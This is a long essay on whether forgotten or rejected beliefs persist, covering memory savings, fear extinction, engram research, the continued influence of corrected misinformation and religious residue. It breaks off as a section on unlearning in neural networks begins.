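Unconscious thoughts are hard to detect because the simplest way to look for one is to ask about it, and considering the question makes the person conscious of the thought. If she agrees that she has had it all along, she may be right, or she may have just formed it. Lucy R., for example, agreed with an idea that Freud had put to her. In 1917, Freud answered this problem by saying that an interpretation has to tally with what is real in the patient. Eagle observes that this leaves open how anyone determines what is real in the patient.

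In a 1906 lecture to law students, also in the *Collected Papers*, Freud discussed a less direct method, an association test that Jung and others had developed. An examiner calls out a word and the subject answers with the first word that occurs to him. A few of the words are connected with the suspected secret, and the rest are harmless. The examiner watches for strange answers, long delays, answers that change when he repeats the list, and disturbances that carry over to the next few words. Freud told the students that he looked for similar signs in his patients, but that a hysteric, unlike a criminal, does not know his own secret.

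Ana's therapist could put "landing" and "footstep" in a list with "teapot" and "Tuesday". If Ana is slow to answer "landing", the word has touched something she feels strongly about. But we already knew that she was afraid, and fear might make her hesitate whether or not she still believes in ghosts.

The word itself may also have made Ana think of a ghost for half a second. Anna Freud, discussing defence mechanisms with the analyst Joseph Sandler, said that a person must be momentarily aware of what she is defending herself against, and that this awareness could even be conscious. James made a similar suggestion about thoughts that people have and immediately forget. If something like this happened to Ana during the delay, the therapist could not tell from her stopwatch whether the thought had been there before she said "landing".

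## Does unlearning erase a memory or inhibit it?

In *Memory* (1885), Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables by heart, left them alone for a while, and then timed how long he took to learn them again. If he relearned a list faster than he had first learned it, something from the first learning had lasted, whether or not he was aware of it.

### Time saved

Psychologists call this measure *savings*:

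savings = (original learning time − relearning time) / original learning time

*Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) gives the example of someone who has to go through a list 25 times to learn it and 20 times to relearn it a day later. He has saved 5 of the 25 repetitions, so his savings are 20 per cent. They would be zero if he needed all 25 again, and 100 per cent if he still knew the list perfectly.

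Ebbinghaus was his own only subject. In 1879 and 1880 he carried out 163 of these tests, most of them on eight lists of 13 syllables, and he learned every list until he could recite it twice without a mistake. Murre and Dros repeated the experiment with Dros as the subject, which took him about 70 hours. The two men's savings were as follows:

| Delay | Ebbinghaus | Dros, in Murre and Dros |
|---|---|---|
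| 20 minutes | 58% | 47% |
| 1 hour | 44% | 37% |
| 9 hours | 36% | 28% |
| 1 day | 34% | 32% |
| 2 days | 28% | 23% |
| 6 days | 25% | 17% |
| 31 days | 21% | 4% |

After the first day Ebbinghaus forgot so slowly that he thought the effect of the first learning would vanish completely only after an indefinitely long time. That is a lot to conclude from one man and one month, and Dros had almost nothing left after a month. (He had learned those lists early in the experiment, when he was learning faster. Correcting for this raises his figure to about 14 per cent.)

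Ebbinghaus knew of three theories about what happens to a forgotten idea. Later ideas may cover it while it stays unchanged underneath. It may sink until it is only a disposition to bring the idea back, as Herbart thought. Or it may crumble, so that some parts are lost and others remain intact. He doubted that anyone could choose between these theories by introspection, and his measurements of the time saved in relearning don't provide a way to choose either. The 21 per cent saving he found could have come from a faint record of a whole list or a clear record of two or three syllables.

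What the figure does measure is easier to see from a short proof by Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*. Suppose a memory gains strength at a steady rate *v* while you study, so that after *L* seconds, when you have just learned the list, its strength is *vL*. By the time you return to it, only a fraction *f* of that strength remains. You then study for *R* seconds to make up the difference:

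*vL* = *f* × *vL* + *vR*

Dividing by *vL* and rearranging gives (*L* − *R*)/*L* = *f*. So savings equal the fraction of the memory that remains, however strong it was at first. This assumes that a memory has a single strength and that learning happens at a constant rate. The second assumption fits another of Ebbinghaus's experiments rather well. He needed 1,270 seconds to learn a set of lists from scratch, but only 454 if he had gone through them 64 times the day before, and between those extremes the time fell almost linearly with the number of repetitions.

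### Neither recalled nor recognised

MacLeod points out in *The Six R's of Remembering* that savings in relearning don't require conscious memory of the first learning. But Ebbinghaus may have remembered parts of his lists when he relearned them, which alone could have saved him time. In the 1970s the psychologist Thomas Nelson found a way to exclude whatever people could still remember.

*A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures* (Groninger and Groninger, 1980) describes Nelson's method. People learned to pair numbers with nouns, such as 17 with QUEEN, and some time later Nelson tested them to find the pairs they missed. He then had them learn some of the missed pairs unchanged and others with the nouns swapped among them. Everyone had already seen all the numbers and nouns, so if they learned the unchanged pairs more easily, they must have kept something about which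 number went with which noun. In 1978 Nelson found this advantage, called savings, even for pairs that people could neither recall nor recognise.

Groninger and Groninger thought the earlier experiment might have put recognition at a disadvantage, because its subjects had learned the pairs by practising recall. They had 35 students learn 20 pairs by recognition instead. Two to four weeks later, the students failed to recall over 80 per cent of the pairs, and recognised only about one in seven of those. They then saw the old and shuffled pairs once. Among the pairs they had neither recalled nor recognised, they recalled 38 per cent of the old and 25 per cent of the shuffled. When they could take as long as they liked, the gap narrowed to 38 per cent against 31 per cent.

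The students might have recognised some of the pairs that the researchers counted as forgotten if the test had been easier. During the original learning, they picked the right noun from five, but in the later test they had to match 20 numbers with 20 nouns on a sheet, which is harder. The researchers had a good reason for this, since showing the right pair among a few wrong ones might have taught it again.

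It is also unclear what the students had kept. Groninger and Groninger suggest that someone might learn 49–MONEY by thinking of the gold rush of 1849, lose the link from 49 to the gold rush, and get it back when she sees the pair again. She could also think up a link for a new pair. But the old and new pairs were both random, so the old ones should have been no easier to learn unless something of the earlier links remained. The old pairs might also have interfered with learning the new ones, but only if they had left some trace.

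The longest delay was 67 years. The psychologist Richard Atkinson memorised sequences of adjectives for his dissertation in 1954, and in *Two case studies of very long-term retention* Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues (2021) had him learn some of the words again, half in the old order and half scrambled. He averaged 2.9 correct words for the old order and 1.6 for the scrambled one, and he did not notice anything special about any of the words. Maxcey and colleagues call the result anecdotal and give no statistics, since one man's scores could easily differ that much by chance.

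### Three ways for a fear to return

Ana rejected her belief, whereas Atkinson had only neglected his adjectives. In animal experiments, the closest equivalent to rejecting a belief is *extinction*. A researcher plays a tone just before a shock until a rat freezes whenever it hears the tone. She then plays the tone repeatedly without the shock until the rat stops freezing.

On the classic Rescorla–Wagner model of learning, the rat has an association between tone and shock, and each trial changes its strength in proportion to the gap between what the rat expected and what happened. If every tone without a shock removes a fifth of the remaining strength, twenty of them leave about 1 per cent. Extinction is then unlearning, and the rat ends up much like one that never heard the tone before a shock. But according to *The computational nature of memory modification*, researchers now widely accept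 that this is wrong, because the fear can come back in three ways:

- *Spontaneous recovery.* The rat freezes again after enough time has passed. In *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions*, researchers tested rats 1 day after extinction and again 28 days later. Three short refresher sessions in between prevented the recovery, so in these rats the effect of extinction lasted only with some upkeep.
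- *Renewal.* The rat loses its fear in one box and freezes again in another. This can be the box where it got the shocks or one it has never seen. *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* (2025) notes that people and pigeons show renewal too.
- *Reinstatement.* The rat receives a few shocks without the tone, and afterwards the tone frightens it again. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* adds that this works better if the shocks happen in the place where the researcher later tests the rat.

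The psychologist Mark Bouton concluded that extinction leaves the first learning in place and adds a second lesson that competes with it. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* explains that the tone becomes ambiguous, like a word with two meanings, and the surroundings help determine which meaning applies. The second lesson depends more than the first does on the place where the animal learned it, so fear tends to return in a new box.

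In the terms we have used for beliefs, the rat's fear is masked. Renewal is good evidence for this, because the researcher changes only the surroundings and gives the rat no new reason to connect the tone with shocks. Spontaneous recovery is also good evidence, because only time has passed. Reinstatement is weaker evidence, because the rat has just learned from several new shocks that its world is dangerous again.

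None of this shows that all of the original learning survives. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* points out that the response usually returns only in part, and that extinction is followed by changes at the synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, that look like weakening of the original connections. Extinction may therefore erase a little of the original learning and inhibit the rest. The three reversals may also have different explanations. *Sex-dependent effects of chronic exercise on cognitive flexibility* cites experiments in which damage to the fornix, a bundle of nerve fibres, abolished reinstatement but not the other two, while damage to the hippocampus abolished renewal but not reinstatement.

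### A reminder and a drug

Some researchers thought they had found a way to remove the original fear. Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a shock (*Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval*, 2000). One or 14 days later, they played the tone to remind the rats of the shock, then injected the amygdala with anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making the proteins a new memory needs to last. In later tests these rats showed little fear of the tone, but rats that got the drug without the reminder feared it as usual.

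The result surprised people who thought that a memory stayed stable once it had settled. Nader and his colleagues argued that retrieving a memory makes it unstable for a while, so the brain has to store it again, which they called *reconsolidation*. If something prevents reconsolidation, the old fear might be gone, leaving nothing that a new box or a stray shock could bring back.

Researchers would not inject anisomycin into a patient's amygdala, so they next tried to change the memory without the drug. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* describes a 2009 study in which Monfils and colleagues reminded animals of the shock, then began extinction while the memory was supposed to be unstable. Extinction at that point was meant to overwrite the old memory with one of safety, whereas ordinary extinction only adds a competing memory.

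*Updating Fearful Memories with Extinction Training during Reconsolidation* summarises a 2010 experiment in which Schiller and colleagues tried this on people. They paired harmless pictures with electric shocks to the wrist and measured fear by how much people sweated. The next day everyone went through extinction. One group saw a reminder 10 minutes beforehand, another saw it 6 hours beforehand, and a third saw none. A day later the fear had returned in the 6-hour and no-reminder groups, but not in the 10-minute group.

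Later researchers have mostly failed to reproduce this effect, which would have been useful to therapists because it required only a picture and a ten-minute wait. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (2026) reports that only a minority of subsequent studies found it. In one study with 244 participants, the fear returned whether or not people had seen a reminder. An experiment in *Are fear memories erasable?* (2012) compared reminded and unreminded pictures within the same small group of people, and again the reminder made no difference.

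Drugs have not been reliable in people either. In *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation* (2017), participants were reminded of what they had learned to fear and then took propranolol, a blood pressure drug that researchers hoped would disrupt reconsolidation. The next day, their fear was about as strong as at the end of training.

Defenders of reconsolidation can reply that the reminders in these studies failed to make the memory unstable, perhaps because they were too weak or too predictable. They may be right, but they could say the same after every failure unless there is a way to check whether a memory has become unstable without looking at whether the treatment worked. For now, there is little reason to think that a well-timed reminder lets people erase a fear.

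### What the light found

The rat experiments have a different problem. A rat that doesn't freeze may have lost its memory, or the tone may no longer retrieve it. Tomás Ryan and colleagues (2015), in *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia*, found a way to test for the second possibility.

An *engram* is the lasting change that an experience leaves in particular brain cells. *United states of amnesia* traces the idea to Richard Semon, who proposed in 1904 that reactivating those cells brings the memory back. Researchers can now try this in mice, using a method described in *How Does the Sparse Memory “Engram” Neurons Encode the Memory*. When the brain cells of these mice are active, they make a protein that responds to blue light. The antibiotic doxycycline blocks this process, so researchers withdraw the drug just before a mouse learns something. The cells active during learning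 become sensitive to light, and a flash can switch them on later.

Ryan and colleagues labelled cells in the hippocampus while mice learned to fear a box in which they got shocks. Immediately afterwards they gave some of the mice anisomycin, which prevented the strengthening of synapses that normally follows learning. The next day the treated mice froze much less in the box than untreated mice did. But when the researchers put the treated mice in a different, harmless box and shone light on the labelled cells, the mice froze about as much as the untreated ones. Since light could still activate the fear, Ryan and colleagues suggested that the pattern of connections between the cells had preserved it. Researchers call a memory trace that light can activate but ordinary cues can't a *silent engram*.

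This makes it harder to read Nader's result as erasure, because both teams used the same drug. But it doesn't refute him, because in their main experiment Ryan and colleagues gave the drug right after the original lesson, before the memory had settled. The drug silenced that new memory, but it might affect an old one differently.

Other researchers have since used light to restore memories that mice had lost for reasons other than a drug. In 2022 *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus* reported that light could restore a memory so weak that mice normally lose it within a day. *Optogenetics* describes work by Roy, Arons and colleagues on mice with an early form of Alzheimer's disease. The researchers used light to strengthen the connections to the labelled cells, after which the mice could remember again.

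*Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* (2023) is about the forgetting of infancy, which is closer to Ana's past. The researchers shocked 17-day-old mice in a box and tested them as adults, at 63 days. The mice froze while the light was on and hardly at all while it was off. Mice that had been in the same box as infants but were not shocked did not freeze under the light, although just as many of their cells were labeled.

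Light alone did not frighten the infant mice that had never had a shock, which is a good answer to the worry that the light might produce a new memory. Light can help to produce a false memory when combined with shocks. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026) lists an experiment in which Ramirez and colleagues labelled cells in mice while they were in a safe box, then used light to reactivate those cells while the mice were getting shocks somewhere else. The mice became afraid of the safe box.

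The worry is more serious if the light is supposed to cure forgetting. In *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation* (2026), researchers used light to reactivate mice's lost memories of another mouse. Two days later, without any more light, the mice gave that mouse no more attention than they gave a familiar cagemate, as though they remembered it. The researchers think the light may act somewhat like a new learning event, which the brain then stores. If so, the lasting memory is partly a new one, built on whatever the light reactivated.

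Some forgetting leaves a less exact record. The 2026 review also lists work by Golbabaei and colleagues in which the growth of new nerve cells gradually made engrams less specific, so that mice became afraid in places where nothing had happened to them. Light would still activate a memory in these mice, but not quite the original one.

Silent engrams also suggest that mice actually have intact records that no ordinary reminder can reach, like the record of Konstantin's forgotten name in the imaginary brain scan. Rowbottom's description fits these mice, since the memory is still present but does nothing in their ordinary lives that would make us call it a belief.

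### A rat that learned the truth twice

A conditioned response is not yet a belief. A rat that freezes at a tone may expect a shock in some sense, but freezing doesn't show that it can use this expectation as a premise or give it up for a reason. Researchers can at least ask people what they expect, and some of the experiments reviewed in *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* recorded whether participants expected a shock as well as their sweating and startle responses. Someone who says that no shock is coming while her palms sweat is in much the same position as Ana in an old house.

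Extinction is therefore a better model of Ana's fear than of her belief. Suppose the therapist has her sleep in a friend's old house until she is calm there, but she is then terrified at her grandmother's. We would expect this from renewal, and it would not be evidence that she still believes in ghosts. She should practise in several houses, including her grandmother's, and perhaps go back now and then for a refresher.

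The rat's case also differs from Ana's because both of the rat's lessons were true. The tone did come before shocks, and later it didn't, so the rat is right to keep both lessons, and it helps the rat to know which applies in which box. Ana concluded at twenty that there had never been any ghosts, not just that they had gone away or that there were none in the library, so her new belief contradicts the old one instead of updating it. The fact that rats keep their first lesson through extinction is therefore a poor reason to think that people keep a belief they have come to regard as false. People may keep it anyway, if Bendaña and Mandelbaum are right about fragments, but showing that requires evidence from people who have changed their minds.

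Engrams are no closer to being beliefs. Reactivating the cells that were active when Ana's grandmother told her about the landing might make her memory of the story more vivid, but Ana can already remember the story without believing it.

Savings are hard to apply to Ana for a simpler reason. Murre and Dros note that the method cannot measure forgetting when people learn the material in a single trial, because they will need one trial to relearn it whether or not they have retained anything. The claim that there are ghosts takes about two seconds to learn. Her grandmother's many rules about ghosts would be better material, and Ana would probably relearn them faster than somebody who had never heard them. But that would show only that she had retained some memory of the rules.

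## Do people who reject a belief still carry it?

Unlike rats in extinction training, people often learn that something they believed was false. Psychologists have tested people after they learned this, within minutes in some experiments and after decades in others.

### A score that meant nothing

In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) tested 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. Each student tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and was then told that she had done well or badly. The researchers later explained that they had fixed the scores in advance and at random. The students accepted this, but those who had been told they did well still rated their ability higher than those who had been told they did badly, and expected to do better in future.

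Psychologists call this *belief perseverance*. The students had rejected the evidence for the belief but not the belief itself, which they still reported when asked. Some may have had other reasons for it by then. A student who hears that she is perceptive might remember noticing that a friend was unhappy, and learning that her score was random gives her no reason to doubt that memory. Ross and colleagues found that the false self-assessments generally disappeared if they also explained to the students how such beliefs outlast their evidence.

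### The empty closet

Later experiments come closer to Ana's situation because the correction denies the claim itself. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, gave 61 students a series of 13 short reports about a warehouse fire. One group read that a closet near a short circuit contained oil paint and gas cylinders, then read six reports later that it had not contained them. A second group read about the paint and gas but got no correction. A third group read from the start that the closet was empty, and also read that a shop across the street sold paint and gas. The students then answered questions that required some inference, such as what could have caused the explosions.

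Those who had read the correction made an average of 3.40 inferences that fitted the paint and gas, even though 80 per cent of them remembered the correction. The average was 3.88 for those who read no correction and 1.13 for those who knew only about the shop. Psychologists call this persistence of corrected information the *continued influence effect*. It doesn't seem to come just from having paint in mind, because those who knew only about the shop hardly used what it sold in their inferences, though 80 per cent of them remembered it.

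In a second experiment, with 81 students, some of the corrected readers also learned that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances.

| What the students read | Inferences that fit paint and gas | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, no correction | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 3.71 |
| The same correction, plus signs of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
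| Empty closet from the start, signs of arson | 2.10 | 0.29 |

The correction alone made almost no difference. When it came with another explanation, readers drew inferences from the paint almost as rarely as people who had never heard about it. They still mentioned the paint and gas about as often as before, but that count included mentions made while recalling the reports, so it is weak evidence that they still believed in the paint and gas. Other researchers have found that corrections alone work better than this. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* reports that a correction typically reduces people's reliance on a false claim, though often not to the level of people who never encountered it.

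The students in the last group (bottom row) made two inferences each that fitted the paint and gas, although nobody had mentioned either to them. The coders had counted any answer that blamed carelessness, which a person can easily blame for a fire without having read about paint. Without this group, we would attribute all 4.14 inferences in the second row to the discredited claim.

The inferences also may not amount to belief. When Johnson and Seifert directly asked the 61 students in the first experiment what was responsible for the fire, only eight blamed the paint and gas. About twenty of the students had read no correction, so even most of those with no reason to doubt that the paint and gas were there didn't blame them. The inference questions therefore seem to measure something weaker than a settled view about the cause. A student who has to suggest what might have produced toxic fumes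 may write "paint" because nothing else in the story would produce them.

Other readers may never have rejected the claim. O'Rear and Radvansky (2020) argue in *Failure to accept retractions* that this contributes to the effect. Someone can remember that the police called the closet empty but think they were wrong.

Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, repeated the warehouse experiment online with 44 French speakers. Each of six questions had four possible answers, one of which fitted the paint and gas, and participants divided ten points among the four. People who had read the claim and its correction gave 21.7 of the 60 points to the paint and gas answers, and people who had read from the start that the closet was empty gave them 15.8. An even split would have given those answers 15 points, so the second group hardly favoured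 them. The difference between the groups was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the 1.52 in the 1994 version. With so few participants, the true figure could be between almost nothing and about 1.3.

Retractions sometimes work completely. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) gave people 27 mostly dull statements about a man called John. Some participants also read a damaging claim, for example that he had had an affair with his best friend's wife, and a retraction a few statements later. In two of three experiments they fully discounted the claim, but in the other they still thought less of John than people who had never read it. Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that a retracted claim may last longer if it fits what people already think. They cite a study by Thorson in which a story about a politician's donor continued to damage the politician after it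 was corrected, but only among participants from the opposing party.

If that is right, Ana was poorly placed to shed her belief in ghosts fully when she rejected it at twenty. Ghosts explained the figure she had seen in the hall at seven, and she had no other explanation for it. Her aunt's pale coat would have given her one, as the petrol-soaked rags did in the earlier example.

### Faulty updating or selective retrieval?

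Psychologists have two main explanations of continued influence. On the *updating* account, a reader builds a mental model of what happened, and the correction would leave a gap in it. She prefers a complete story to a correct one with a gap, so she never fully removes the false claim from her model. On the *retrieval* account, she stores both the claim and the correction. The claim comes to mind automatically, but recalling the correction takes effort, and sometimes she fails to recall it.

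If the updating account is true, the reader still uses the old belief whenever she thinks about the fire, so it isn't dormant. The retrieval account makes the belief more like a masked disposition, because remembering the correction in time stops her from relying on it.

In one version of the updating account, readers draw conclusions from a false claim before it is corrected, then fail to find and revise them all. If so, an immediate correction should reduce the claim's influence. But Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, found that people who read the correction immediately made as many inferences from the false claim as people who read it later. This doesn't rule out the idea that people keep the claim because they have nothing to replace it with.

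Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested the updating account more directly. Their 435 participants read that a pharmaceutical company had poisoned a river, and later that there was no evidence of this. Each statement came from either a reputable journalist or an unreliable blogger. Some participants learned the source just before reading the statement, and others only after reading it and answering nine questions about how they understood the situation. All participants did other tasks for 45 minutes before the final test.

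People who learned about the sources in time blamed the company more after a journalist's accusation than after a blogger's, and less after a journalist's retraction than after a blogger's. Learning about the sources too late made no difference, even though people still had the information well before the final test. Hey and colleagues conclude that the sources affected how people built their picture of events, and that purely retrieval-based accounts are wrong.

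That is good evidence that updating matters, but someone who favours retrieval can object to the delay. Hey and colleagues chose 45 minutes partly so that any loose association between a statement and its source would fade. Participants who learned about the blogger late may have forgotten which statement was his. We also can't tell from the experiment how much of the accusation survived the retraction, because all 435 participants read both. Some believed the accusation more than others, but there was no comparison group that had never heard it.

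Other evidence favours the retrieval account. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes experiments that used a change of location to separate a claim from its retraction. If the updating account is right, this change should make the two harder to fit together and so strengthen the continued influence effect. In the second experiment, it weakened the effect. Hey and colleagues themselves say the two accounts are compatible, and both are probably true of readers.

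Both accounts can also explain why repeating a false claim while correcting it helps. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (2026), an explicit reminder of the original claim made people rely on it less and remember the retraction better. The reminder may have shown them exactly what to change, or tied the correction to the claim so that they recalled the two together. Either way, Ana would do better to tell herself that the figure in the hall was not a ghost than to avoid the word "ghost".

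### Does understanding a claim mean believing it?

Connor Desai and Reimers (2019), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions*, ran the warehouse experiment with a small change. They told the comparison group that "a closet reportedly containing cans of oil paint and gas cylinders" had been empty, so this group only encountered the claim as false. This group later referred to the paint and gas as often as the people who had first read about them as fact.

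Connor Desai and Reimers thought the false claim had influenced both groups. Laurent and colleagues reply that the correction may have worked, leaving the first group no worse off than people who had never been misled. A bolder possibility is that people who read that the paint wasn't there briefly believed it was.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert called this the *Spinozan* theory, after the philosopher Spinoza. On this theory, we accept a claim as we understand it, and rejecting it is a second step that takes effort. On the more familiar view, which Gilbert associated with Descartes, we first understand a claim and then accept or reject it. Gilbert compared the Spinozan mind to a library that tags only its fiction. If the librarian is interrupted before tagging a novel, the next reader will take it for fact.

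Mandelbaum (2010), in *The Architecture of Belief*, defends a strong version, on which people reflexively believe every proposition they entertain. He argues that this would explain other puzzles, such as why people's estimates stay too close to a number they have just seen, and why stories they know to be fictional frighten them. He also says the theory will probably turn out to be false, like every other proposal about how the mind is organised, but he defended it again in *Thinking is Believing* (2014).

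Gilbert, Krull and Malone tested the idea in 1990. People read sentences that supposedly defined words of the Hopi language, such as "A monishna is a star", each followed shortly by the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone interrupted them and they had to press a button. Interruption made them more likely to later remember false sentences as true, but not true sentences as false. Gilbert would expect this if pressing the button had kept them from tagging the sentence.

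The result depends on the sentences used. Few people know whether a monishna is a star, or have a reason to remember that it isn't. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) found that interruption did not have this effect when learning that a statement was false was informative. Vorms and colleagues (2022) repeated the Hopi experiment and varied how plausible the sentences were. After an interruption, people tended to remember implausible sentences as *false*, including some that the experimenters had marked as true. Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2013) told people in advance which sources were reliable, and found that they remembered falsehood as well as truth.

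So people probably do accept some things by default, especially if they know nothing about the subject and are in a hurry. That isn't enough to support Mandelbaum's theory, which applies to every proposition, even absurd ones. It also doesn't help much with Ana's case. An interruption may keep someone from rejecting a claim in the first place, but nobody interrupted Ana, and she has had fifteen years to reject hers.

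### Slow to agree that the Earth moves

Most adults agree that the Earth goes round the Sun, though many thought otherwise as small children. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2012), in *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions*, asked 150 undergraduates to judge as quickly as they could whether 200 statements were true. The statements included some on which intuition and science agree, such as that the Moon goes round the Earth, and similar ones on which they disagree, such as that the Earth goes round the Sun. The students were slower and less accurate when intuition and science disagreed, in all ten subjects tested, which ranged from astronomy and genetics to fractions.

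Shtulman and Harrington repeated the experiment in 2016 with 37 professional scientists as well as undergraduates, and the scientists hesitated too. In both papers, the researchers conclude that the childhood theory coexists with the scientific one and that a person has to suppress it each time.

They may be right, but the delay could have another explanation. For example, 1/13 is bigger than 1/30, but it is tempting to deny this because 13 is smaller than 30. Hardly anybody has a stored belief about those two fractions, so the temptation must arise on the spot. People still correctly believe that 30 is bigger than 13, and in a hurry they may misapply this to the fractions, so the temptation needn't come from a mistaken theory of fractions left over from school.

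The same could be true of the Sun. It appears to cross the sky every day, and this may incline an adult to say that it moves, just as it did when she was six. That would be a fresh inference from what she sees, and she would have to resist it even if no trace of her childhood theory remained. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum expect people to retrieve a stored belief faster than they can infer a new one, but the students' response times can't show which of the two happened. The students were timed on the right answer, and either a stored belief or a quick inference could have slowed them down.

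A better test would use a belief that people once held only because they were taught it. Before 2006, schoolchildren learned that Pluto is a planet, and children who started school later mostly didn't. Nothing about the night sky suggests that there are nine planets. If people in their forties are slower than teenagers to reject "Pluto is a planet", after allowing for how fast each group answers other questions, the delay must be related to what the older group learned. It might still come from a memory of the old lesson rather than a surviving belief, but it couldn't come from an inference that everybody makes.

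In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) asked physical scientists at leading American universities to judge explanations that give nature a purpose, such as "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Some of the scientists had only about three seconds for each explanation. They accepted more of the bad explanations than the unhurried scientists did, but still did well on control questions. Scientists accepted fewer bad explanations than undergraduates or other members of the public, but no fewer than humanities scholars, so training in science apparently did not reduce acceptance more than training in the humanities did.

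In Schwitzgebel's terms, a hurried "yes" is a judgment and may be a poor guide to what someone believes. A chemist who says yes in three seconds and takes it back in ten has not shown that she believes trees are trying to help us. She may have read "so that" loosely, to mean only that animals can breathe as a result. Or she may be disposed to believe in purposes whenever she lacks the time to think, a readiness Audi would distinguish from belief. We can't tell whether this disposition is left over from her childhood, because nobody in the study was known to have grown up without it.

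### Daring God

In *Atheists become emotionally aroused when daring God to do terrible things*, Lindeman and colleagues (2014) asked 16 atheists and 13 religious people in Finland to read statements aloud and measured their skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Some statements dared God to do something awful, such as drown the speaker's parents. The atheists said they found these less unpleasant than the religious participants did, but their skin responded as strongly.

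Talking about your parents drowning is upsetting whether or not you believe in God. Lindeman and colleagues therefore tested 19 more atheists, who also read statements that only wished for such things. The atheists responded more strongly to the dares than to the wishes, so the upsetting subject alone can't explain their response to the dares. But a dare is also more aggressive than a wish, and sounding so reckless in front of a researcher is unpleasant. I would like to see the atheists dare Zeus, in whom none of them has ever believed, to test whether this explains the difference.

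Even if God is what makes the difference, the study doesn't separate atheists who used to believe from those who never did. The response might be left over from a lost faith, or it might just as well be a feeling that anyone in a country with churches picks up from hearing that people don't talk to God like that. We also can't conclude that atheists and believers respond equally, because a comparison of 16 people with 13 could easily miss a fairly large difference.

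Jenson (2015), in *The Belief Illusion*, would draw a more radical conclusion from results like these. He points out that physicists came to accept molecules because thirteen different methods of counting them gave nearly the same number. If belief were real in the same way, we would expect different methods of detecting it to agree, but people's words and actions often indicate opposite beliefs. He thinks cognitive science should therefore give up the category of belief, as chemistry gave up phlogiston, the substance that burning things were once thought to release.

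Jenson's argument would put an end to the question of what atheists really believe, but sweating is a poor test of belief, since people also sweat at horror films and before exams. A thermometer and a set of scales give different readings for a parcel because they measure different things, and the difference doesn't show that the parcel has no weight. The argument is better suited to measures that ought to agree, such as what a person says about God today and what she says next week, or whether she reasons from the claim that he exists.

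In *The divided mind of a disbeliever*, Järnefelt, Canfield and Kelemen (2015) measured judgments instead of sweating. They showed non-religious adults in the United States and Finland pictures of natural things such as mountains, and asked whether some being had purposefully made them. People who had to answer in under a second said yes more often than people who could take their time. Those who thought of nature itself as a kind of agent were especially likely to say yes, but this did not account for the whole effect.

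The researchers suggest that the tendency comes partly from evolved biases and partly from culture. If evolution gave it to everyone, lifelong atheists should have it too, and theirs can't be left over from an earlier faith. It would be more like the temptation to say that the Sun moves, which we may feel anew long after we learned better.

### People who left and people who never joined

Van Tongeren and colleagues (2021), in *Religious residue*, made the comparison that these studies lack. They first surveyed 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, and compared those who were religious, those who used to be, and those who never had been. In their thoughts and feelings about religion, and in some of their behaviour, former believers were generally less religious than current believers but more religious than people who had never been religious. A second, preregistered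 study found the same pattern.

Unlike Lindeman's results with atheists, this comparison provides evidence about the effect of a religious past. If the results reflected only a bias or an absorbed taboo common to all non-religious people, those who had left a religion should have resembled those who never had one. They didn't, so it is reasonable to think that their past contributed to the difference.

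People who have left religion had more than belief in their past, however. In a later study, Van Tongeren and colleagues found that they were still relatively likely to volunteer. A woman who grew up in a church also had religious parents, and may still have religious friends and a habit of helping at the food bank. She can keep helping there without believing in God, if she likes the people or thinks the hungry should eat. Volunteering is therefore a residue of a religious past, but it gives us no reason to suspect a dormant belief.

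The researchers also sorted people by whether they *identified* as religious, which isn't the same as believing. Some people stop calling themselves Catholic because they are angry with the bishops, but go on praying. A few such people among the former believers would pull the group's average towards the religious end, even if everyone who had actually stopped believing was just like a lifelong atheist. We can't tell from an average whether most people in the group have kept a little of their religion or a few have kept nearly all of it.

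A study could test for the belief more directly by comparing siblings who went to the same church, some of whom believed and then stopped while others never believed. They would have much the same taboos and the same food bank. As in the warehouse experiments, the researcher could then test what they infer. She might describe a man who recovers from an illness after his congregation prays for him, and ask each sibling to divide ten points among four possible reasons for his recovery. If the former believers give more points to the prayers than their siblings do, although both groups say that nobody hears prayers, that would be better evidence of a surviving belief than sweating in response to a dare.

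## Is knowledge removed from a neural network deleted or dormant?

Researchers who try to remove what an artificial neural network learned from some of its training examples can compare the result with a second network, trained on the same set without those examples. A close equivalent for Ana would be a second childhood without her grandmother's stories, which nobody can give her.

### Where a network keeps what it has learned

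A neural network does a great many simple sums. Each of its units, or *neurons*, multiplies the numbers it receives by *weights*, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the total. The weights usually start out random. In training, a program gives the network an example, measures the error in its output, and changes each weight slightly in whichever direction would have reduced the error:

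new weight = old weight − *η* × slope

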